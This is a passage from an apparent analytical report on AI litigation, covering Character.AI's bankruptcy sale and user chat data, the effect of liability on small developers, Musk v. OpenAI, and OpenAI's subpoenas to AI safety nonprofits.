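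The company had warned in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would shut the platform if nobody made a suitable offer. On 2 December it announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the auction and would keep the app running. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part of the bid at $24.7 million. The buyer was formed only in November and belongs to a venture fund run by the New York firm Octave Advisors, according to *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026). The sale still needs approval from Judge Brendan Shannon, who is due to hear the matter on 7 and 8 December.

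The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia oppose the sale because it covers chats from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026). Users had confided in bots that posed as therapists and doctors, and some of the chats were sexually explicit. The data also includes the risk scores that Character.AI gave to users it had flagged. Such scores come from monitoring for danger, so a safety measure had produced a list of vulnerable people that could pass to a new owner.

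The company answered in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the buyer is not a data broker and needs the chats so that users can keep their accounts. It also said that no under-18 accounts or associated data would transfer, which meets the states' most serious complaint except for children who gave a false age. Adults have less protection, because the contract depends on a court order moving the chats without further consent and its privacy promises end when the sale closes (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). The company's standard contract for bidders had already left out all nine conditions that the states wanted (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). Judge Shannon could still write conditions into his order.

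Bankruptcy pauses private lawsuits against the company, though states can usually still seek court orders to protect the public. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company asks to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. If the judge agrees, a family harmed before the sale generally can't sue the new owner and has to claim a share of the old company's remaining money.

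Character.AI should have some money left for people with claims against it. It had $59.4 million in the bank when it filed for bankruptcy, Disney still owed it $12.5 million, and the buyer's cash would bring the total to about $97 million. If it kept losing money at the August rate until the end of the year, about $75 million would remain, less the fees of the bankruptcy lawyers and bankers. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts at more than $50 million, and nobody knows what the undecided claims are worth. Insurers have reimbursed some of its settlements and might pay towards others. Families can also still pursue Google and the founders, because the Supreme Court held in the 2024 Purdue Pharma case that a bankruptcy plan can't release other parties from claims without the claimants' consent.

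Families that haven't sued yet are in the worst position. The company says its 163 million users are not creditors and proposed to tell them about the case through blog posts and notices in the app (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors*). Bankruptcy courts set a deadline for claims, and a parent who finds a child's chats next year may miss it.

For children, the suits against Character.AI still look like a net gain, because the company had stopped open-ended chats with minors almost a year before it failed. The insolvency puts part of that gain at risk. Character.AI says the buyer is committed to its safety standards, but a new company with few assets besides the app has little to lose if it breaks that promise. Closing the app wouldn't necessarily have been safer, since many users would have moved to other companion chatbots. The reluctance of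 those 28 buyers and investors may do more good in the long run, because anyone raising money for a companion chatbot will now have to explain how it treats children, even if nobody has sued.

### Defence costs and small companies

People who worry about consolidation argue that lawsuits favour the largest developers because the cost of defending a case is largely fixed. A motion to dismiss takes about as long to write for a company of 80 people as for one of 8,000. If a case cost $5 million to defend as far as summary judgment, that would be nearly all of Character.AI's revenue in its best month, but less than an hour's revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

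Damages aren't necessarily lower for smaller defendants either. The minimum award per work in copyright cases is the same for a startup as for Google. Anthropic could afford its $1.5 billion settlement with authors partly because it had just raised $13 billion from investors.

Ross Intelligence, the legal search startup, had no such cushion. Thomson Reuters sued it in May 2020. That December Ross announced that it would close, and its founders said the suit had left them unable to raise money. Ross kept defending the case for more than five years after it stopped operating, so legal fees alone can't explain the closure. Investors couldn't tell what the claim would cost until a court ruled, and a startup with a few months' cash can't wait that long.

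This is a more serious problem than the fees because it doesn't depend on who is right. Ross eventually lost, so the suit removed a company that had infringed copyright, but Ross would still have closed if the Third Circuit had later ruled in its favour. A large company can sue a small competitor on a weak claim and get most of what it wants before any judge considers the merits.

Several things reduce the burden on small companies. Lawyers who work for a share of the damages prefer defendants that can pay, which is one reason so many chatbot suits name OpenAI. Insurance can spread the cost, as it did for Character.AI, though insurers are now excluding AI from many policies. Legislators can also exempt small companies from a statute, as California did with SB 53, but negligence law has no similar exemption.

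### Are fewer developers safer?

If lawsuits reduce the number of AI companies, safety might improve. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race in which each team can move faster by taking fewer precautions and the first to finish wins everything. Adding teams can make a disaster more likely, particularly when taking risks matters more than skill, because each team has less chance of winning unless it takes fewer precautions. A regulator can also watch five companies more closely than fifty. Large companies can pay damages for larger accidents, so they have more reason to prevent them.

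Others argue that concentration is itself a danger. A few companies that control the most capable systems have great influence over the politicians who are supposed to regulate them, including on liability. Customers who dislike one company's safety record have fewer alternatives. If thousands of products run on the same two or three models, one flaw can affect all of them at once.

Both arguments are reasonable, but they apply to companies racing to build the most capable systems, and the companies that lawsuits have helped to close were not in that race. Ross made a search tool for lawyers. Character.AI, by Adams's account, had stopped developing its own foundation models and was adapting open-weight ones, which anyone can download and modify. The cost of computing power keeps far more companies out of the race than legal costs do. Consolidation through lawsuits is therefore likely to reduce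 the choice of AI products without much changing the race at the frontier. It would probably reduce catastrophic risk much less than Armstrong and his co-authors would predict.

### Moving out of reach

A company might also respond to lawsuits by moving. Whether that helps depends on the kind of law it wants to escape.

Copyright law is territorial, so it matters where the copying happens. Getty Images, the photo agency, sued the British company Stability AI in London for training the image generator Stable Diffusion on Getty's pictures. Stability had trained the model on computers in the United States. Getty dropped the training claim near the end of the trial in June 2025 because it had no evidence that any training took place in Britain.

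Getty still argued that Stability was distributing an infringing copy in Britain by offering the finished model there. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this in November 2025 because the model doesn't store the pictures, though she found limited trade mark infringement where early versions had reproduced Getty's watermarks. On her reading, a developer can train a model abroad and sell it in Britain without infringing British copyright in the training data. A week later, a Munich court took a different view in a case against OpenAI, holding that a model that had memorised song lyrics contained copies of them.

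*Getty* shows what a developer could gain by choosing where to train, but it isn't evidence that anybody moved to avoid a lawsuit. Stability rented American computers from Amazon, as companies all over the world do. Training in the United States also didn't protect it from being sued, since Getty has sued there too.

A company can't easily avoid injury claims by relocating, because the victim's location matters more than the developer's. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021), the Supreme Court let people sue Ford in the states where they had crashed, even though Ford had designed, built and first sold the cars elsewhere. Ford did so much business in those states that it could expect to be sued over accidents there. A chatbot company with millions of users in California would be in much the same position if it moved its offices to Texas.

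The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if officials there blocked the company's conversion to a more conventional for-profit structure. The report was less alarming than it sounded, because the executives were worried about an attorney general's power over a charity's assets rather than damages suits. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave. After the company reached an agreement with the state that October, Sam Altman wrote that he had promised Attorney General Rob Bonta not to threaten to leave if sued. OpenAI was still in San Francisco when Bonta sued it a year later.

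Companies have reincorporated in other states after losing in court. A Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla in January 2024, and by June Tesla's shareholders had voted to reincorporate in Texas. Some other companies have also left Delaware. The state of incorporation determines which law governs disputes between shareholders and managers, so a company can escape Delaware law in those disputes by moving. Reincorporating doesn't protect it from a customer's injury claim, and I know of no AI developer that has moved its research or headquarters abroad because of American lawsuits.

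A more realistic worry is that users will switch to foreign models. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish capable open-weight models. An American court might claim jurisdiction over one of these companies, but China doesn't allow foreign lawyers to take depositions on its territory, and its courts seldom enforce American judgments. If liability made American chatbots much more restrictive or expensive, some people would run a foreign model on their own computers, and a victim would have no practical way to sue the developer.

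Lawsuits don't appear to have caused much of the shift to open-weight models so far. These models are cheap and easy to adapt, which is why Character.AI adopted them. When an American company builds a product on an open-weight model, users harmed by it can still sue that company, whoever trained the model.

### Light aircraft and childhood vaccines

American history has clearer examples of companies that stopped making a product than of companies that moved. US manufacturers shipped almost 18,000 light aircraft and other general aviation planes in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Cessna stopped making piston-engined planes in 1986 and blamed product liability. The industry put its liability costs at about $210 million in 1985, when it shipped some 2,000 aircraft, or more than $100,000 per aircraft shipped. That figure was so high partly because people were suing over planes that had been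 flying for decades, while few new ones were being sold.

In 1994 Congress barred most suits against the manufacturers of small aircraft more than 18 years old. Cessna kept its promise to resume making small planes if the law passed. But the industry's annual shipments had recovered only to about 2,800 by 2000, well short of the 1978 peak. High interest rates, the loss of tax breaks and a large supply of durable used planes had also hurt sales, and the law couldn't change those.

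More surprisingly, accidents became less likely once aircraft owners could no longer sue the manufacturer, apparently because pilots and owners took more care. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) found this by comparing aircraft just before and after they passed the law's age limit. The finding is evidence against the view that liability always reduces accidents, though it probably applies less to chatbots, because a distressed teenager can't do much to make a chatbot safer, whereas a pilot can inspect an engine.

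The exit of vaccine manufacturers directly threatened health. In the early 1980s, parents sued over brain damage they attributed to the combined vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Two of the three main suppliers withdrew in 1984, and federal officials advised doctors to postpone booster doses because of the shortage. The price per dose rose from well under a dollar at the start of the decade to $11.40 in 1986. *Changing Rules in Tort Law and the Market for Childhood Vaccines* (Manning, 1994) attributes most of the increase to the cost of litigation. Later research found little support for the claim that the vaccine caused lasting brain damage.

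Congress responded in 1986 with a fund, paid for by a tax on each vaccine dose, that compensates injured children without requiring proof of fault. Families have to apply to the fund before they can sue a manufacturer. The statute also requires doctors to report certain reactions, so it combined protection for manufacturers with compensation for victims and better information about harm.

Society needed the vaccine whether or not it was profitable, and every missing dose left a child exposed to whooping cough. Few people would say society needs a companion chatbot for teenagers in that way. The vaccine case is a better guide to an AI system that diagnoses disease or finds flaws in hospital software, because people could die if the supplier withdrew it.

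In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) tested the relationship between liability costs and innovation, using data on large American manufacturers in the early 1980s. Companies with low to moderate liability costs spent more on research and introduced more new products as those costs rose, presumably because they were designing safer versions. At very high liability costs, the effect reversed. For the average company, liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15 percent.

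Makers of light aircraft and whooping cough vaccine were probably past that peak. Large AI developers are probably well short of it, since even the biggest settlement so far didn't stop Anthropic from expanding. A startup may reach it with its first lawsuit, but Viscusi and Moore studied large, established companies, so their results don't show where the peak lies for startups. They also measured research and new products rather than injuries, and AI companies can innovate quickly without becoming any safer.

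## Musk v. OpenAI and safety arguments made by a rival

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, over promises made to him as a donor, came closer than any other to breaking up a leading AI developer. Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015, gave it about $38 million and left its board in February 2018. He launched a competitor, xAI, in 2023 and sued OpenAI in federal court in August 2024. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), he told the jury that the only way to keep AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from people trying to make money from it. When a rival makes a safety argument like this in court and loses, judges, officials and the public may be less willing to listen to the next person who makes it.

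### The claims and the remedies

Two claims against OpenAI, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, reached trial. The main one was breach of charitable trust. A donor creates a charitable trust by giving property for a specific charitable purpose, and the recipient breaches the trust by using the property for something else. Musk said he gave his money on the conditions that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and make its technology open source. The other claim was unjust enrichment, which requires a defendant to give up a benefit that it would be unfair to keep. Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. Musk also accused Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, of aiding the breach.

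Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who also oversees the federal cases against Meta, described OpenAI's transformation in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary and moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property there. It capped investors' returns, but the nonprofit would get a share of the remaining profits only after investors had made more than $250 billion.

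Musk wanted the defendants to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports that he also asked the court to unwind the for-profit company and remove Altman and Brockman from their posts. His damages expert attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's early support, about 3,500 times what Musk had donated.

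Neither of Musk's conditions, nonprofit status and open source, was a safety rule. A nonprofit may face less pressure to release a model early, but open source is a doubtful remedy for dangerous AI, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. If Musk had won on every point, OpenAI's models might have become harder to control.

OpenAI answered that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever, and that Musk was trying to hobble a competitor. Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control of the company, tried to merge it into Tesla, and abandoned it when they refused. In February 2025 he and a group of investors had offered to buy OpenAI's assets. Musk's companies were also suing OpenAI elsewhere. A judge dismissed xAI's trade secrets case in June 2026 (South China Morning Post, *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026),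 but an antitrust case was still going in September (Katz, *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*, 2026). OpenAI called the charity suit part of an "ongoing pattern of harassment" in a statement quoted by Bloomberg Government (*OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*).

### The verdict on timing

The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Gonzalez Rogers had nine jurors hear the evidence and advise her, but she would decide the claims herself because Musk was seeking remedies that judges rather than juries traditionally grant.

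California allows three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust, so Musk had to show that he neither knew nor should have known of the breach before August 2021. He argued that OpenAI had changed gradually, and that the breach became clear only when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and OpenAI removed the limits on investors' profits. The defence had strong evidence against this. Altman had sent Musk the terms of the for-profit subsidiary in 2018 and a draft announcement in 2019. Microsoft's lawyer also showed the jury a September 2020 post in which Musk wrote that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Musk said Altman had reassured him afterwards.

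On 18 May the jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Timing was the first question on their form, so they never considered whether a trust existed or whether OpenAI had breached it. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding at once and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reports that she told the parties there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding.

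Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced that he would appeal, according to The Decoder (2026). OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the decision substantive. He said Musk had held back his claims to use them against "a competitor you can't compete with", as quoted in Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled on any appeal as of early December 2026. An appeal would be hard to win, because appellate judges rarely overturn a factual finding supported by substantial evidence.

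### What the jurors heard about safety

Musk's lawyers called one AI expert, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has studied AI for nearly fifty years. Russell proposed to testify that AI is a transformative technology, that it carries serious risks unless researchers learn to understand and control it, that companies have strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI) despite those risks, and that the risks could become catastrophic if nobody deals with them.

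OpenAI asked the judge to exclude Russell altogether. At a hearing in March, its lawyer objected most strongly to an estimate that AGI posed an existential risk to humanity of 1 to 3 percent a year for ten years, Local News Matters reports. That compounds to roughly 10 to 26 percent over the decade. The lawyer said the figure had no scientific basis and might make jurors worry about their own families.

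In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California admitted three of Russell's four opinions. OpenAI had argued that they were irrelevant because Russell had not studied its safety practices. She disagreed, because the danger of AI was part of Musk's explanation of what OpenAI had promised and how pursuing profit broke that promise. She excluded the opinion on catastrophe because it relied on other people's probability estimates, which Musk's lawyers had confirmed Russell did not adopt as his own. An expert witness may not simply pass on what others have said.

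The ruling left some doubt about whether Russell could mention catastrophe without giving numbers. On 30 April Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that Russell could, but the judge refused to allow any mention of extinction or catastrophe. When Molo protested that the risk was real, she replied, "I believe that you believe that." She also told the lawyers that there might one day be a federal trial about whether AI had damaged humanity, but "that is not this trial".

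Russell testified on 4 May about discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and chatbot users who spiral into psychosis. SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial* reports that he also warned of a "winner take all" struggle, in which the first company to develop AGI would gain a growing lead over the others. Jurors sent in questions about AI safety, but the judge would not let the lawyers answer them. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026) points out that Russell's evidence could explain why the race for AGI is dangerous but couldn't show that OpenAI had broken a particular promise.

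Most of these limits came from the type of claim, and a donor with no AI company would have faced them too. In a charitable trust case, the danger of AI matters only as background to what the donor and the charity agreed. The ruling on the fourth opinion depended on Russell's sources, and an expert who had worked out and could defend a probability of his own might have been allowed to give it. In a suit like California's, which accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, the danger is in dispute, so a judge would have much less reason to keep evidence of it from the jury.

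Musk's ownership of xAI hurt him more directly. His lawyers tried to exclude evidence about the company, but Gonzalez Rogers called his involvement "highly relevant" to his credibility and financial motives. Savitt then got Musk to confirm that xAI was for-profit and had not made its newest models open source. He also confronted Musk about calling OpenAI's safety team "jackasses", according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026). When Savitt asked about OpenAI's "safety card", an informal name for a system card, Musk answered, "Why would it be a card?", although xAI publishes similar documents for its own models.

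Savitt suggested that Musk's fears grew sharper whenever somebody else was in charge, which let him weaken the safety argument without arguing that AI was safe. Outside the jury's presence, the judge had pointed to the same contradiction, calling the trial "a gigantic irony" because Musk was building the technology that he said was too dangerous for a profit-seeking company.

### Did Musk discredit the argument?

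People who worry that a rival's lawsuit could backfire expect it to lead the public to treat warnings about AI as a business tactic and to let companies portray independent critics as the rival's allies. They also worry that the rival may lose a claim on a technical point when a better plaintiff could have won it.

There is little sign that the public became more sceptical about the dangers of AI, although nobody appears to have polled people on this before and after the trial. Protesters gathered outside the courthouse every day, and their signs criticised both sides. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* concluded that neither side had offered a reassuring account of how to govern AI. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the trial exposed the flaws and "outsize ambitions" of the few billionaires who control the technology. Reporters mostly criticised the two men rather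 than the idea that AI could be dangerous, and if anything their stories strengthened the case for outside oversight.

The trial did not stop officials from raising AI safety in court either. Florida sued OpenAI the month after the verdict, and eight more states and then California sued it in the autumn. The states that sued in the autumn had much better evidence than Musk because of the July break-in at Hugging Face, so the trial may still have made officials more reluctant.

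Independent critics probably suffered more. The advocacy group Encode filed a brief supporting Musk's request to block OpenAI's restructuring in December 2024. Twelve former OpenAI employees followed in April 2025 with a brief arguing that the company would violate its mission if it ended the nonprofit's control. They filed as amici curiae, outsiders who advise a court without being parties to the case. They were not working for Musk, and several had criticised OpenAI's approach to safety long before. But Musk's lawsuit was the only case in which they could make the argument to a judge, and OpenAI later used it to demand documents from advocacy groups, including records of any links to him.

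### Who else could have sued?

Encode and the former employees could advise the court but probably could not have brought the case themselves. For a long time, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), the state's supreme court extended the right to trustees and others with a "special interest" in the trust, but not to the general public. Former staff who believed in a charity's mission would have had great difficulty showing such an interest.

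Musk had a better chance as a donor. OpenAI argued that he had no right to enforce a trust and that he had given up any interest by donating mostly through intermediaries, including donor-advised funds. These accounts, run by companies such as Vanguard and Fidelity, take ownership of the money but let the donor recommend where it goes. Gonzalez Rogers rejected both arguments in January 2026. She relied on modern trust law, which treats a donor as having a special interest, and on a 2005 case in which a California court let a donor sue the UCLA Foundation over an endowed professorship. She added that if using intermediaries defeated a donor's rights, only the state could enforce a large share of charitable gifts.

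Few other donors could have brought a stronger case. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that works on AI risk, was another large early supporter of OpenAI and pledged $30 million in 2017, which it described as general support. Under the rules that Gonzalez Rogers applied, a gift for an organisation's general purposes does not create a trust. Musk at least had emails about governance and a text telling Altman that he didn't want to fund something that went in "the wrong direction".

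If the jury was right that the deadline had passed before Musk filed, his lawsuit could not have wasted a good case. The verdict binds only the parties, so it doesn't stop an attorney general, who in California has ten years to sue over a charitable trust.

Musk's motives may still have contributed to the defeat. The jurors had to decide whether he was a donor whom OpenAI had gradually deceived or a rival who had waited until OpenAI was worth attacking. His ownership of xAI made the second account easy to believe. A donor who knew the same facts but owned no competing company might have persuaded them. The jurors gave no reasons beyond their answer on timing, so the effect of Musk's motives cannot be known.

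An appeal could do more damage than the verdict. The January ruling on donors helps anyone who funds a nonprofit AI laboratory on conditions, but other courts don't have to follow it because it is a trial judge's opinion. On appeal, OpenAI could defend its victory on any ground the record supports, including its argument that Musk never had the right to sue. If the Ninth Circuit accepted that argument, federal trial courts in the western states would have to dismiss similar suits by other donors, although California's state courts could still decide the question differently.

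### What came out in discovery

Discovery in the case made public detailed records of how OpenAI's founders had discussed its structure. The most damaging were private notes that Brockman kept on his computer. In November 2017, around the time of a meeting at which the founders assured Musk that they were committed to the nonprofit, Brockman wrote that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". A b-corp is a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. He also wrote that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert the nonprofit without Musk, and that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

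The record also includes a March 2018 email that Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote after Altman described plans for a commercial venture. Scott wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about the plans. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open effort so that its staff could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI the next year.

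At the trial, former OpenAI directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley spoke about their decision to fire Altman in 2023, which the company reversed within days. Jurors also heard that Altman owned stakes worth more than $1.65 billion in companies that have since signed multibillion-dollar deals with OpenAI, such as the fusion developer Helion Energy.

This evidence is much more about how OpenAI's leaders kept their promises than about the dangers of its models. It is still relevant to safety because much of the public's protection from frontier developers comes from voluntary commitments. Anyone deciding how far to trust a company's published safety policy can now read how two founders discussed an earlier commitment in private. Executives at other companies may respond by keeping no notes, much as Meta's lawyers taught its researchers to leave findings out.

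The evidence most directly about safety never reached the jury. On 17 May 2024 Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, posted about why he had left and wrote that the company's safety culture had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Musk's lawyers offered the posts only to help show that Musk had sued in time, and Gonzalez Rogers found them irrelevant to that question. A plaintiff with a claim about safety itself would have tried to call Leike as a witness.

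### The attorneys general's agreements

The suit also put pressure on OpenAI while it was restructuring. In December 2024 the company announced a plan under which its nonprofit would give up control of the for-profit business. Musk asked for a preliminary injunction to stop it. According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025 because she considered it a "toss-up" whether a trust existed, but she offered an early trial because of the public interest in the conversion. Fortune (2025) reported that she also indicated she would be inclined to block the plan if there was a trust. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host quoted in *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, thought she seemed "very sympathetic to Musk" on whether OpenAI was violating the public's trust.

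Two months later OpenAI dropped the plan and said that the nonprofit would keep control. It credited discussions with civic leaders and with the attorneys general of California, where it is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. Musk's suit was only one of the pressures. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, had told the court in December that she was reviewing the plan, and in April a group of former employees, AI researchers and law professors had written to both officials asking them to stop it. The ruling in March gave OpenAI another reason to compromise, since it now knew that a judge might undo a conversion.

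Jennings and California's Rob Bonta reached agreements with OpenAI in October 2025 and did not object to a revised plan. The for-profit business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. The nonprofit kept about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint and remove the directors. OpenAI agreed that those directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns, on safety and security questions. A safety committee under the nonprofit can require the company to reduce a model's risks or stop its release, and the company must notify the attorneys general of major governance changes.

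Jennings and Bonta obtained these commitments without a trial, while Musk obtained none of them in almost two years in court. The safety powers in the agreements also fit the danger he described better than his demand for open source did. The attorneys general could bargain because nobody doubted their right to sue. OpenAI also needed a quick answer, since investors could withhold billions of dollars if it had not restructured by the end of 2025. The company could not get a similar deal from Musk, who sued as a donor, because he wanted to remove its leaders and the attorneys general could still have objected after a settlement with him.

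At trial, jurors learned only that OpenAI had negotiated with the two offices. The judge excluded the agreements themselves because nobody from either office would be there to answer questions about them. She noted that California's memorandum disclaimed any effect on other cases.

The agreements have their own weaknesses. When they took effect, nearly all of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to control. Enforcement depends on the two attorneys general, whose successors may care less about AI. The most specific safeguard in the agreements, the power to stop a release, would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face nine months later, because OpenAI was still testing the models involved.

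## OpenAI's subpoenas to advocacy groups

As part of its litigation with Musk, OpenAI sent subpoenas in 2025 to nonprofits that opposed its restructuring but weren't suing anyone. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were reviewing the restructuring at the time. A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony, and a party to a lawsuit can send one to people outside it.

### What OpenAI asked for

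At least seven groups have disclosed receiving subpoenas from OpenAI, according to Hayden Field's (2025) Verge article *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. Encode was the obvious target because it filed a brief supporting Musk. The others were The Midas Project, a watchdog whose founder, Tyler Johnston, is its only employee; the Future of Life Institute, led by Max Tegmark; Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST); the campaign group Ekō; the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI); and the San Francisco Foundation, a grant-making charity.

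OpenAI sent two subpoenas in August, one to Encode and one to the group's general counsel, Nathan Calvin. A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's subpoena to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprints the nine demands for documents in *OpenAI #15*. Six concerned Musk, people OpenAI suspected of working with him, or attempts to buy OpenAI, including Musk's $97.4 billion bid that February.

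The other three went much further. OpenAI asked Encode for the name of everyone who had ever funded it, with amounts and dates, and for every document it had about OpenAI's governance or any possible change to it. It also asked for everything about SB 53 "or its potential impact on OpenAI". Encode was then helping to pass SB 53, a California safety law. LASST's subpoena reportedly covered two other California bills, one of which might have blocked the restructuring. Johnston said the demands on him amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had talked to about the restructuring.

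OpenAI had some legal basis for asking about Musk. Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al* records that the company countersued him in April 2025 over an alleged "harassment campaign". Evidence that he was secretly paying OpenAI's critics could have helped its case. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, wrote that it was odd for a safety group to side with Musk and that Encode's undisclosed funding raised "legitimate questions". He called the subpoena routine and said the word "all" in its demand about SB 53 was standard language that lawyers on each side then negotiate down. He denied that OpenAI had opposed the bill, although it had asked the governor to treat companies as compliant if they had signed certain federal or international safety agreements.

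Some of the suspicions had little evidence behind them. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that OpenAI suspected a link between CANI and Musk because CANI's chair lived in a house owned by Tesla Place, LLC. The elderly couple behind the firm had named it after the street's former name. Musk did give the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. The San Francisco Foundation says it told OpenAI at a meeting months earlier that it had no relationship with him.

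Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that speaking up might put his career at risk but that "this doesn't seem great", and that OpenAI should not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, praised some of the company's safety work but condemned the "dishonesty & intimidation tactics" in its policy work, according to Sharon Goldman's *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025).

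Michael Page, a former litigator who had also worked at OpenAI, criticized the subpoenas. He accepted that OpenAI could seek evidence from outsiders about Musk's alleged harassment if its requests were narrow and it had grounds for them. But he pointed out that Encode's brief already disclosed its funding, and that The Midas Project, LASST and Ekō had filed no brief. The four groups had in common their public campaigning against the restructuring. Page wasn't neutral, because he had worked on one of those campaigns, but anyone can check his point about the briefs against the court record.

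The breadth of the demands is hard to explain as a search for Musk's money, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI's executives meant to frighten anyone. Timothy Lee, a journalist who said he had never seen a company behave this way in 20 years of covering such cases, thought it plausible that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and supervised them badly. That explanation became less likely when Kwon defended the subpoenas after reading the complaints.

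### How a lawsuit reaches outsiders

In a federal case, Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a party's lawyer sign a subpoena and have it delivered without asking a judge. A judge normally sees it only if the lawyer and the recipient can't agree. The documents must be relevant to a claim or defence and worth the trouble of producing, and the lawyer must not impose an undue burden on the recipient. But the recipient usually has to hire its own lawyer to enforce those limits.

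A subpoena's recipient can object in writing, normally within 14 days, and then doesn't have to hand over the disputed documents unless the other side gets a court order. Encode sent an objection. Calvin says OpenAI never replied, while Kwon says the two sides' lawyers had civil exchanges in which Encode denied having some documents and refused to discuss others. OpenAI doesn't appear to have asked a judge to enforce the subpoena, and in mid-October Kwon wrote that discovery had closed.

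No court seems to have ruled on the demands to the nonprofits. The closest ruling, in August 2025, concerned OpenAI's request for documents from Meta about Musk's bid, which Musk had tried to get Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to join. Musk's lawyers objected that this "expansive discovery" had nothing to do with the current phase of the case, according to The Star's *Musk's lawyers try to stop OpenAI obtaining bid documents from Meta* (2025). The magistrate judge had earlier allowed some discovery about the bid, but spoke of reconsidering after seeing how much OpenAI was trying to "drive through this opening". *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that further discovery on the subject had to wait. Calvin fairly cites the judge's remarks as a rebuke to OpenAI's whole approach, but the remarks didn't release any nonprofit from its subpoena.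 The Future of Life Institute received its subpoena on 2 October, more than a month later.

Objecting to a subpoena costs far less than complying with it, but it still costs money. If a lawyer charged $600 an hour and spent 40 hours reading the demands, searching a sample of messages and negotiating, the bill would be $24,000. The Midas Project took in less than $75,000 in the year before its subpoena, so that would be about a third of its income or more. OpenAI's lawyers, by contrast, could reuse most of the text of one group's subpoena for the next.

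James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the groups' legal fees. Rule 45 sometimes requires this. In *Legal Voice v. Stormans* (2013), the Ninth Circuit held that when a judge orders an outsider to comply with a subpoena, the party that wants the documents must pay any significant expense, and that $20,000 was significant. The outsider in that case was also an advocacy group, a women's rights nonprofit. But a group that objects successfully, or whose opponent gives up, is never ordered to comply, so it pays its own lawyer unless a court finds that the subpoena was an abuse.

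### Why anti-SLAPP laws don't help

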